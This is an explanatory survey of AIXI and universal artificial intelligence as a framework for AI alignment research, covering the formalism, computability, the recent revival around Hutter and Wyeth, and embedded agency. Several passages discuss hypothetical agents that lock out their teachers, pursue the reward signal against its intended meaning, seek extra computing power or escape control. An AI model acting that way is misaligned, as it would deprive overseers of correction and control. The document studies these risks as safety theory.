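# Recent defenses of AIXI as a guide to AI alignment

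## What is AIXI, and who has been defending it since 2023?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent starts with no particular knowledge of its world, has unlimited computing power, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced the model in 2000. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it. Universal artificial intelligence (UAI) is the theory of AIXI, its variants and its approximations.

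AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Theorists in the field have mostly cited AIXI to show what a theory of agents can get wrong. But since about 2023, a small group around Hutter and Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, has argued that AIXI is still one of the field's best guides.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observed that with unlimited computing power, playing perfect chess becomes trivial but driving a car does not. Nobody had stated mathematically what it means to do well in a world whose rules one does not know, and Hutter offered AIXI as that statement. His original motive had little to do with safety.

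### The definition, step by step

At each step $t$, an agent sends an action $a_t$ to an environment, which sends back a percept $e_t$. The percept consists of an observation $o_t$, which is whatever the agent sees, and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lays out this setup in full. The setup assumes very little about the environment, because a percept may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

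An agent that knew its environment could simply calculate the best policy. AIXI does not know it, so it needs a way to predict, and here Hutter built on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $l$ bits is $2^{-l}$. Solomonoff's probability for a string of data $x$ is the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$:

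$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is the universal computer, $p$ runs over the programs whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. $M$ is the universal distribution. After a long run of 010101, the program "print 01 forever" is short and carries most of the weight. A program that prints the same run and then breaks the pattern needs extra bits to specify where the break comes. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten of them cut it by a factor of 1,024. Algorithmic information theory (AIT) is the wider mathematics of measuring information by shortest programs.

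Leike and Hutter recount a guarantee for Solomonoff induction. If a computable process generates the data, and a predictor that knows the process makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E$ errors plus a surplus that grows only with the square root of $E$.

AIXI needs the same thing for worlds that respond to what the agent does. It therefore mixes environments where Solomonoff mixed programs that print strings:

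$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu \approx 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

The subscript $1{:}t$ means "from step 1 to step $t$". $\nu$ (nu) is one candidate environment, and $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability it assigns to those percepts if the agent takes those actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which $\nu$ does not predict. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approach from below. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$, and it determines the starting weight $w_\nu$. The weighted sum is $\xi$ (xi), which gives AIXI the second half of its name. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the method to two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham's preference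 for the simplest.

Experience then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. Write $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$. When percept $e_t$ arrives, the weight of each environment changes to

$$w(\nu\,|\,h_{1:t}) = w(\nu\,|\,h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(e_t\,|\,h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\,|\,h_{<t}a_t)}$$

The fraction is the probability $\nu$ assigned to the percept divided by the probability the whole mixture assigned to it. An environment gains weight if its probability was higher than the mixture's, and its weight becomes zero permanently if it assigned the percept probability zero.

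Last comes the choice of action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the planning rule in a form that, for AIXI at step $t$, amounts to this:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The number $m$ is the last step of the agent's life, and "arg max" means "the action that attains the maximum". The formula is easiest to read from the right. For every possible history before step $m$, the agent finds the final action with the highest average reward. Each sum over percepts is an average weighted by the probabilities $\xi$ assigns. The agent then does the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. Maximizing and averaging alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. If the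 agent's life has no end, the theory multiplies later rewards by shrinking discount factors to keep the total finite.

Two environments are enough to show the machinery at work. In each, the agent can go left or right.

| Environment | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

With one round to play, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for left and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the reward is 0, environment A's weight falls to 0 and B's rises to 1, because that outcome had probability zero under A. If another round follows, AIXI goes right and receives a reward of 3.

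Planning further ahead can change AIXI's first move. Suppose going left gave a reward of 1 in both environments, so the agent learned nothing from it. Over three rounds, always going left gives a total of 3. Going right first gives only 0.6 on average, but it reveals the environment. From then on the agent gets 1 a round in A or 3 a round in B, which averages 1.4. The expected total is 0.6 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 3.4, so AIXI goes right first. It has no separate rule for exploring because the planning formula already includes the value of information. If B's weight is only 0.01, the expected total from going right first drops to 2.07, so AIXI goes left all three times and never learns which environment it is in.

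### Why no computer can run it, and what else critics object to

AIXI is uncomputable because it sums over all programs. Some programs run forever without producing their next symbol, and no general procedure can tell these from programs that are merely slow. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of the mixture rises toward the true value, but it cannot calculate how much error remains.

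Choosing an action is even harder. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can output guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter consider limit-computability the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since an ideal without it cannot guide practical research. They proved that AIXI in its original form, with an endless future, is not limit-computable. One cause is that when two actions have exactly equal value, establishing that they are equal may take forever, even though either would do. The other is that the original definition of long-run value in effect assumes that the interaction never ends. They obtained a limit-computable version by changing the definition of value and allowing the agent to come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value.

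Hutter called uncomputability AIXI's major drawback from early on. He proposed a reduced version, AIXI*tl*, that outperforms every agent limited to programs of $l$ bits and $t$ units of time. Its computing time is on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ even when $l$ is only 100 bits.

Critics have other complaints. AIXI is Cartesian, meaning that it treats itself as outside its world, like a video-game player outside the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a widely read statement of the problem, uses AIXI as its example of such an agent. AIXI also ignores computing limits, so it doesn't explain how a mind with finite time should use that time. It depends on the choice of programming language, since a world that is simple to describe in one language may be complicated in another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that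 the effect of this choice on AIXI need not disappear with experience. Finally, AIXI's reward comes from outside. Hutter expected humans to supply it and so "dictate what is good and what is wrong", but AIXI maximizes the reward signal regardless of what those humans meant by it.

Most of the well-known informal critiques of AIXI are more than a decade old and appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment theory first comes out. Paul Christiano published one in December 2011, Rob Bensinger published two in March 2014, and Nate Soares published another that June. The forum's topic page on *AIXI* calls the model "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", meaning that it is unrealistic but students have to picture it before moving on to harder cases.

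### The revival

The recent work began at Google DeepMind with *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. In it, Catt, Grau Moya, Hutter and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behavior instead of searching through every possible plan. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it comes to perform as well as AIXI. Their stated aim was to find a theory for a technique that already worked in game-playing systems such as MuZero.

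The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) followed in May. It is written for students near the end of a first degree, whereas Hutter's earlier book on the theory was notoriously dense. Hutter and colleagues describe the new book as both a prequel and a sequel, since it teaches the background mathematics from the start and then covers twenty years of later results, with algorithms for readers to implement. According to the contents list, the final part, "Safety and Discussion", has one chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and one on the philosophy of AI. The closing discussion covers whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether someone inevitably will, and what might follow.

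Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are, for the sake of alignment), announced the book on LessWrong in *New intro textbook on AIXI*. Altair doubted that it contained novel results and repeated two familiar complaints, that AIXI is not embedded in its world and that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for agents. Altair was still excited, seeing progress in basic theory as critical for safety. A commenter who had recently submitted a game-theory paper with Hutter recommended the book as a first introduction and noted that, because it incorporates Leike's negative results, it makes weaker claims than its predecessor about what AIXI is sure to learn.

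That summer, Wyeth began a LessWrong sequence, *AIXI Agent foundations*, to argue directly to alignment researchers that UAI should be a central paradigm for their field. Wyeth wants to turn the usual complaints about AIXI into precise statements within the theory, and expects that many of the problems can then be fixed or will turn out not to matter in practice. A post on whether AIXI could learn to protect its own hardware came out in August 2024, a list of open problems in September, and a long reply to the critics in January 2025. In an April 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter applied this approach by trying to prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Many people had claimed this, but Wyeth could find no solid proof. According to Wyeth's forum post about the paper, the work was funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks.

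In late July 2025, two days before a symposium at Imperial College London, Hutter (2025) announced a website for researchers in the area in *AIT&ML Community Hub*. Wyeth had built most of the site, and in August invited alignment researchers to join through the post *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*. Hutter wanted more regular meetings, funding for some independent researchers, and mentors for the many student applicants he had no time to advise. The mathematician Boumediene Hamzi planned a reading group on the new textbook, and Aram Ebtekar, another AIT researcher, helped set up the community. Most of the community's intended members came from outside LessWrong's circle.

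On 22 July 2026 the group announced AIXI Labs, a London non-profit with a core staff of three: Wyeth as executive director, Hutter as research director and Ebtekar as founding research scientist. The name also stands for "AI X-risk Initiative", where X-risk means a risk to humanity's existence. The founders set two aims. The first is to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence would be dangerous. This matters most if alignment is so hard that science would eventually prove it and justify a pause, because it would then help to have the proof early. The second is to develop safer agents, building on Michael Cohen's work on cautious variants of AIXI, and to get the leading AI companies to adopt the methods. The founders think this can succeed only if alignment is fairly easy and superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive, and they are not sure of either.

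Their money comes from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving separately supports Wyeth. The laboratory aims to strengthen one particular conclusion, which invites some suspicion, but the founders promise to publish contrary findings too. They also report that Wyeth is moving from curiosity-driven theory toward direct safety work, partly because Wyeth's earlier view of the limits of language models led to poor predictions.

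Career incentives are another reason for caution. Wyeth's post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026) opens by warning that they may bias its author toward a positive assessment of the theory. The same caution applies to Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-wrote the Self-AIXI paper, the textbook and the embeddedness paper, advises Wyeth's doctorate, and directs research at the laboratory Wyeth runs. Wyeth names Cohen, who has spent most of a career on safety in the AIXI setting, as the main exception among agent-foundations researchers, who more often cite AIXI as a negative example.

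Wyeth also cites successful machine-learning researchers who are interested in the subject. Shane Legg studied AIXI before co-founding DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recommended algorithmic information theory for understanding how trained systems generalize. This is weak evidence, because researchers who looked at AIXI and lost interest seldom write about it, and Wyeth concedes that such cases are harder to notice.

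## Why would an uncomputable agent tell us anything about real AI systems?

Wyeth, Hutter and their colleagues give four answers: AIXI's failures are instructive, it has roughly the same components as a modern AI system, it is the simplest model in which the alignment problem appears, and its method of prediction explains why learning works. The answers differ in how closely a real system must resemble AIXI for them to hold.

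### Turning criticisms into theorems

Of the recent defenses, Wyeth's January 2025 reply to the critics relies least on AIXI resembling real AI systems. Most critics already accept that AIXI describes a very capable agent in some restricted setting. Wyeth argues that if AIXI breaks down outside that setting, exactly how it does so should show where alignment is hard. Critics have mostly made only the informal claim that it breaks down, whereas researchers in computational complexity routinely formalize their obstacles as theorems.

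Nate Soares objected that AIXI is no use for studying agents that modify themselves, and Wyeth agrees that this is true of the original model. Wyeth would like to prove that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, and then to find the smallest change that lets them. Developers who knew what that change was could avoid making it. Leike and Hutter published a result of this kind in 2015. They showed that there is no general guarantee that AIXI eventually does well, because with a badly chosen programming language it can judge exploration too risky and never collect the data that would correct that judgment.

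Wyeth's own replies were often as informal as the criticisms. In the post's first title, Wyeth promised rebuttals to nearly all of them, but later called this "a drastic overstatement". Wyeth now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough. Wyeth first dismissed one of them, Paul Christiano's argument that hostile hypotheses could distort the universal distribution, but now finds it plausible.

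A harder problem, raised by one reader, is that any real system will be only one of many possible approximations of AIXI, and a theorem about one approximation doesn't apply to another without a further theorem. Wyeth called this a good point. A proved failure of AIXI is a warning about a real system only if that system shares the feature that caused the failure.

### What researchers can see and change

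In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth compares research programs by what each takes for granted about access to an agent's insides.

| Research program | Where researchers would intervene | Wyeth's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Causal incentives | A causal diagram of the agent's situation | Researchers may assume that the agent sees the world as the diagram does |
| Assistance games | The exchange between a person and a machine that tries to learn what the person wants | A real machine deals with a terminal, and it is unclear what a terminal wants |
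| Debate | The rules of an argument between strong AI systems before a weaker judge | The rules do not address systems that draw the wrong lesson from training |
| Singular learning theory | The fine structure of a network as it learns, mostly through the choice of data | Nobody knows which outcome to select for |
| Natural latents | The concepts inside a trained model, once researchers have exposed them | Progress will be difficult |
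| UAI | A learned predictor that researchers can query but not read, and an explicit goal | Real systems may offer less access than this |

Wyeth thinks the last row has turned out to describe modern AI fairly well. Developers first pretrain a network to predict text. Its internals are mostly opaque, but it gives explicit probabilities for what comes next. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the network according to rewards. A safety method designed for AIXI would therefore need things that engineers already have or might plausibly get.

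AIXI resembles real AI systems least in how it plans. It derives its actions from its predictions by a formula, so a researcher could in principle inspect or alter that step. Reinforcement learning changes a network's behavior directly and leaves no separate planner to inspect. Wyeth concedes this but adds that explicit predictions are available "at least before" reinforcement learning.

Wyeth's fallback argument is that theorists should prepare for better access to AI systems than they now have. Future methods might expose the predictor, keep an agent focused on short-term feedback, or make it cautious when its hypotheses disagree. If such methods arrive, someone should know how to build a safe agent with them. This is a reasonable use of theorists' time, but the argument rests on the hope that engineers will develop these methods, not on any similarity between AIXI and present systems.

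### The simplest model that contains the problem

One can also defend AIXI without believing that real systems are becoming more like it. In the announcement of AIXI Labs, Wyeth provisionally adopts what the founders call the "modest stance", the view that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

The founders describe that problem as one of teaching. People want an agent to act competently and somewhat independently on their behalf, without interfering with the teaching while it is still going on. Textbook reinforcement learning leaves this out because it assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that an agent can recover from anything it does, and so can try everything and learn from its mistakes. That assumption fails if the agent can permanently lock out its teachers. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds with traps of this sort, so a theorist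 can at least ask how an agent should behave near one.

The founders say they would instead study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for such worlds if any existed. They think requiring efficiency in the worst case rules out too much, since AI has always relied on learned shortcuts for problems that are intractable in general.

This supports "rich enough" better than "minimal". Even in a model with two possible worlds and one trap, an agent has to decide whether to explore. Such a model leaves out the agent's ignorance of what the possible worlds are, and including that requires a very large class of hypotheses. It is less clear whether the class has to contain every program.

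### Why learning from examples works

The most ambitious answer concerns AIXI's predictor. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that the only known justification for any conclusion about unseen data comes from algorithmic information theory (AIT).

Their example is a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. A learner sees that the function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11, and must predict where it sends 0. Sixteen inputs remain, each with 19 possible outputs, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Each possible output for 0 occurs in exactly $19^{15}$ of them, so a learner that treats all functions as equally likely has learned nothing about where 0 goes.

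Most people would guess $f_1(x)=x$. But the function

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

also fits, and it sends 0 to 9. ("mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19.) Classical learning theory recommends choosing from a small family of functions, because a small family is unlikely to fit the examples by accident. The straight lines form a family of 361 functions that contains $f_1$. The cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$ also form a family of 361, and that one contains $f_2$. The theory does not tell a learner which small family to use.

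Experience alone cannot settle the matter either. Even if the learner has already solved many such problems and straight lines always worked, the solution to the next problem is one more unseen value of a larger function, which maps problem numbers to solutions, and the same count applies. The difficulty also applies to evolution. If a population of creatures began with every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

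So we need some preference to begin with. Solomonoff's method prefers short programs, but the length of a program depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues propose to measure length from an "information vantage point", which is everything the observer can already look up. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who can look it up. Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer that can consult a stored record $q$, such as a snapshot of the internet. If another programming language is more convenient, $q$ can contain an interpreter for it. From our vantage point, a short rule picks out $f_1$ after a single example, while picking out $f_2$ takes about as much information as the three examples contain.

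Let $M^q$ be the universal distribution for a computer with access to $q$. Let $p$ be the full code of a rival predictor, and $\mu_p$ the probabilities that it assigns. A predictor that gave the actual data $x$ a probability of $P$ has a loss $L$ of $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. Theorem 3 of the paper implies that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c.$$

The left side is the rival's lead. $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that Solomonoff induction would save on $x$ if it had access to $p$ as well as $q$, and $c$ depends only on the reference computer.

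In the proof, Solomonoff induction with access to $p$ does about as well as the rival, because one program in its mixture runs the rival's code. The rival's lead therefore cannot be much larger than what Solomonoff induction would gain from seeing that code. For example, a rival that has stored 1,000 random bits of the test data can win by about 1,000 bits, but one whose code contains endless random digits unrelated to the data gains no more than the constant. An older bound would have been useless in the second case because it grew with the length of the rival's code. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data, even using randomness, so nobody can write a much better predictor without already having the relevant information.

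The guarantee is comparative, so on data that look random to every predictor in the comparison, Solomonoff induction does badly along with the rest. The guarantee also covers only prediction, whereas an agent's actions affect which data it sees. And it applies to a predictor that nobody can run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows why this matters. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor then incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step, while a program that uses the same construction predicts the sequence perfectly.

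### Do neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

There is a good theoretical reason to think neural networks could approximate Solomonoff induction. If a network is trained on sequences from many sources and training succeeds perfectly, its predictions match those of a Bayesian mixture of the sources, weighted by how often each came up. Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this result in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs, with caps on program length and running time. A network trained this way adapts to a new sequence as it reads, without changing its parameters, much as Solomonoff induction would. Raising the caps should bring it closer to Solomonoff induction.

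The experiment used networks trained for the purpose, whereas ordinary language models learn from human text. Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that training data cannot determine what a network does on inputs it has never seen, so the networks' success must depend partly on a bias that existed before training. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues found signs of such a bias. When they set a network's weights at random, it computed yes-or-no functions with short compressed descriptions far more often than others. But they measured simplicity with a standard compression algorithm, and Sterkenburg objects that a preference for what one such algorithm compresses well is not a preference for short programs in general.

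Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, concluded that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. They used the theory to develop a practical method for choosing a few worked examples to give a model, which selects those on which it is least confident. In text classification, this worked better than choosing the examples on which the model was most confident, especially for smaller models. The result is useful, but many theories of learning would also predict that hard examples teach more.

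*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) rejects the conclusion. Zenil and colleagues argue that training for next-word prediction rewards a network for matching its data and does not weight programs by length, though they allow that a network might learn to weight them that way anyway. On their reading, Wan and Mei show that a trained model can supply part of Solomonoff's sum over programs, but have to assume that the rest is negligible.

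They also report tests of 26 language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The tests compared each model with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has come up so far. A mixture of predictors that gives this rule a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits behind it. After 24 digits, on each model's worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the 3.32-bit limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

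The 3.32-bit standard is strict. Solomonoff induction also contains the counting rule, but its weight depends on the length of its program, and a weight of $2^{-10}$ would permit a lag of 10 bits. The three models whose lag levelled off are therefore compatible with something like Solomonoff induction. The three that kept falling behind are evidence against it, since a universal mixture cannot fall behind indefinitely. Another weakness of the test is that it considers only the probabilities of the three digits and discards the rest, which for one model was up to 83% of the total.

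In a second test, Zenil and colleagues checked whether each model behaved like some mixture of 177,591 listed programs. In 80 of 91 comparisons, the model did not. But Solomonoff induction would also fail this test, because it reserves some probability for programs that are not on the list. Larger models were not reliably closer to the ideal. The verdict also applies only to purely statistical language models. Zenil and colleagues describe newer systems such as Fable and Astra as combining networks with symbolic methods, and regard them as better candidates.

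One of their smaller experiments bears on whether favoring simple rules improves prediction. Each predictor was given 16 bits from each of 48 hidden rules and had to predict the next 64. A small network trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. A mixture of candidate rules weighted toward short programs got 65%, and an equal mixture of the same kind of candidates got 75%. Searching among explicit rules helped, but favoring the short ones did not. However, the experimenters had chosen the hidden rules evenly from four families, which removes some of the advantage a preference for simplicity would have if simple rules were more common.

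*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much error a network can add by only approximating the ideal mixture. Let $\eta$ be the network's average shortfall from the mixture in bits, and $w$ the mixture's starting weight for the environment the network actually meets. Up to constant factors, the mixture's total error is at most $\log(1/w)$, and the approximation can add $\eta/w$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $w=2^{-20}$, the limit on the mixture's error is 20, and the added error can be about 10,500. Averaged over all environments by starting weight, the added error is only about $\eta$.

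A predictor can replace its forecasts with coin flips after some very rare opening sequence and hardly affect its average performance. Li and Teng suggest that this partly explains why some models do well on benchmarks but fail badly in unusual cases. It also makes it harder to carry safety guarantees from the ideal to a real network, because the situations that worry safety researchers, such as a system's first real chance to escape control, are rare in training.

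Sterkenburg doubts that the question has a definite meaning. Any program that makes predictions counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction if one designs a universal computer that emulates only that program within some finite limit. Advice to approximate the ideal amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg suggests that this advice doesn't require the mathematics.

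The information vantage point is a partial reply because it gives a reason to prefer one computer over another. But Ebtekar and colleagues let $q$ include the weights of a pretrained model, and from that vantage point the model is a short program. So the claim that a network approximates universal induction can be proved wrong only if researchers fix the vantage point and the limits in advance.

### Do real agents converge on AIXI?

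The founders of AIXI Labs believe that reinforcement-learning agents that have long horizons and keep learning as they work approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They acknowledge that the claim needs more rigor. They do not yet know how limited computing power affects the preference for simplicity, or whether some other predictor would be a better ideal than Solomonoff's.

A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but questions whether the systems that companies build will do so. AIXI solves a problem in which reward is simply the thing to maximize, whereas developers use reward as a signal to elicit behavior they want. They have settled on pretraining followed by short tasks with a fairly secure reward channel, which keeps the signal working. The commenter argues that developers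 will move to longer tasks only if the signal still works there, because an agent that ignored what the signal meant would be useless to them.

Wyeth addresses a related doubt in the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. Companies want systems that work for weeks and learn as they go. Such a system would receive many updates during a task and could probably tell from them how well it was doing. Developers reward success, and little else, across a huge range of tasks. Wyeth therefore expects, without much confidence, that a system that generalizes well from this training will end up pursuing reward in general.

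Wyeth's argument is about what training encourages, while the commenter's is about which kinds of training developers will keep using, so neither fully answers the other. Evidence could bear on both. The commenter would like to see a series of agents that get steadily better at working out what people want, until one of them starts to disregard the intended signal as AIXI would.

Even if real systems converge to AIXI, theorems about the limit may be of little use before then. Wyeth grants that statements about AIXI will at best hold for real systems "only asymptotically". The guarantees worth transferring are therefore those that still hold despite large constant factors. Wyeth suspects that such factors would spoil an attempt to give an agent exactly the right values, and so thinks more about keeping agents under control.

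*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers on progress beyond human-level AI, makes more limited use of the theory. Its co-authors include Wyeth, Hutter and Legg. Forecasters usually approach superintelligence by extending current trends, and the report adds AIXI as an upper bound. It measures intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, though a specialized learner may do better on a particular benchmark.

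Knowing the upper limit on an agent's performance is not enough to predict how capable real systems will become, or how they will behave as they improve. Genewein and colleagues admit that "a significant gap" remains between the theory and current practice, and that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide instructions for building an engine. They do see a route from current practice to the theory, in which pretraining produces an increasingly universal predictor and explicit planning is added on top. But they consider it an open question whether today's agents plan in that sense, or learn to do it implicitly through reinforcement learning.

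There is little evidence that the theory helps with forecasting. Wyeth's earlier view of the limits of language models "has overall not paid rent in correct predictions", as Wyeth admits in the AIXI Labs announcement. The definition of AIXI does not imply that language models would stall, so the mistake does not refute the theory. But knowing the ideal agent well did not help Wyeth judge what real systems would be able to do.

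## Can the theory describe an agent that is part of its own world?

A real AI system runs on hardware that its own actions can affect and that other agents can inspect, copy or damage. *Embedded Agency* objects that the original AIXI model leaves this out. AIXI's defenders agree, but they dispute how much the omission matters, and they have built variants in which the agent is part of its world.

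### The anvil

Suppose engineers run a close approximation of AIXI on a computer inside a robot. Some programs in its mixture stop returning percepts after a certain action. AIXI counts this as zero reward from then on, so it can represent something like death. But none of the programs describes the computer that picks the robot's actions. The robot might therefore drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, which critics call the anvil problem.

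Hutter has long answered that people believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine. Wyeth was not convinced at first, and the two eventually found that they had been defining AIXI's behavior differently after histories containing actions it would not have chosen.

Suppose an engineer pulls a wire, and the robot's arm moves right although AIXI chose left. The usual version of AIXI takes "right" as its recorded action, which matches the arm's movement, so it has nothing to explain. In August 2024 Wyeth proposed a version that ignores the record and recalculates, from its percepts, what it would have chosen at each earlier step. This version works out that it chose left and sees through its camera that the arm went right. It then gives more weight to programs in which pulling the wire changes the movement.

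Wyeth proved that this version handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its world. Let $f$ be a rule by which something alters the agent's actions, $\mu$ the environment, and $\mu_f$ the same environment with the alteration built in. Then

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The left side is the expected reward of the modified agent while $f$ alters its actions, and the right side is the expected reward of ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$. If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ is one of the environments AIXI considers.

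The step from wires to anvils is informal. Engineers must first tamper with the machine harmlessly, and the agent must then infer that an anvil would alter its actions permanently. Wyeth expects this inference because a simple theory covers both cases, but the theorem does not establish it, and AIXI has no general guarantee of acting well in $\mu_f$. The argument also assumes that the agent can recalculate its past choices exactly. A real approximation of AIXI that gained computing power would disagree with some of its earlier choices and might class them as tampering. Wyeth thinks such an agent might seek more computing power to reduce the "tampering", but has not been able to prove it.

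The comparison with humans supports less than Hutter wanted. People avoid injury largely because it hurts, and a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that people who feel no pain do blind themselves or lose limbs to neglected wounds. Wyeth agreed that engineers should build in something like pain by lowering the reward when sensors detect a risk of damage. AIXI could then learn to avoid such signals long before it knew what they meant. This fix is plausible, but it depends on designers foreseeing the danger, whereas the objection was about what the agent can work out for itself.

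### Agents whose code others can read

Soares's 2014 critique uses a game in a small simulated world. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and a trader called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if it can check in advance that Rob will keep to the deal. It checks by reading the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer, which must hold a simple program that drops the cargo and does nothing else. A short hand-written program can win. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, never wins, however long it trains, because it controls only its output register and Omega also checks the others.

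In Soares's second game, Rob and Omega get 2 points each if both cooperate. Rob can instead take 3 and leave Omega with 0, but only after a long computation to find out how. Neither player reads the other's code, but Omega can detect the heat from Rob's processor. If the heat rises, Omega defects and both get 1. In Rob's place, AIXI*tl* always heats the processor, because it runs through an enormous number of programs at every step, so it always ends with 1.

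Wyeth replied in January 2025 that such situations almost never arise, and that humans would do badly in them too. For example, a patient whose doctor demanded a particular brain scan before giving treatment could do little more than steer their own attention. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability by having a fixed inner planner choose what a separate workspace computes.

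With the workspace, the agent would win the first game if Omega looked only at the workspace. In the second game, the workspace would help only if the agent could also pause the inner planner, which produces its own heat. The claim that code-readers are rare also fits people better than software, since developers can copy a program, read its memory and run it on any input.

A related objection is that AIXI follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argues that another superintelligence could exploit such an agent, for example through credible threats. Wyeth answers that the agent could foresee this and either hide its code or design a successor that nobody can exploit. But AIXI theory does not describe handing control to a successor, because its planning formula assumes that AIXI itself will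 choose every later action.

Wyeth's other answer is stronger. An adversary usually has to run a complicated program to find out what it will do. An agent that knows this cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy the adversary is running, so it has a causal reason to act as it would want the copy to act.

The planning formula also explains Wyeth's concession about self-improvement, because an agent that already finds the best action cannot get better at finding it. Wyeth treats self-improvement as a further obstacle to face after someone has built an aligned agent of roughly human ability. A commenter objected that AI software engineers of human ability would build their own successors.

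### An agent that predicts its own actions

The most direct fix is to use one predictor for both the agent and its world. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent joint AIXI. It applies the universal distribution to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if a single program had generated both, and uses the resulting predictions to plan.

This means that Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world, so it follows evidential decision theory. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and the first gives the agent a 90% chance of going left while the second gives it 10%. Once the agent goes left, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, before any percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI both would stay at 0.5, because its environments do not predict actions.

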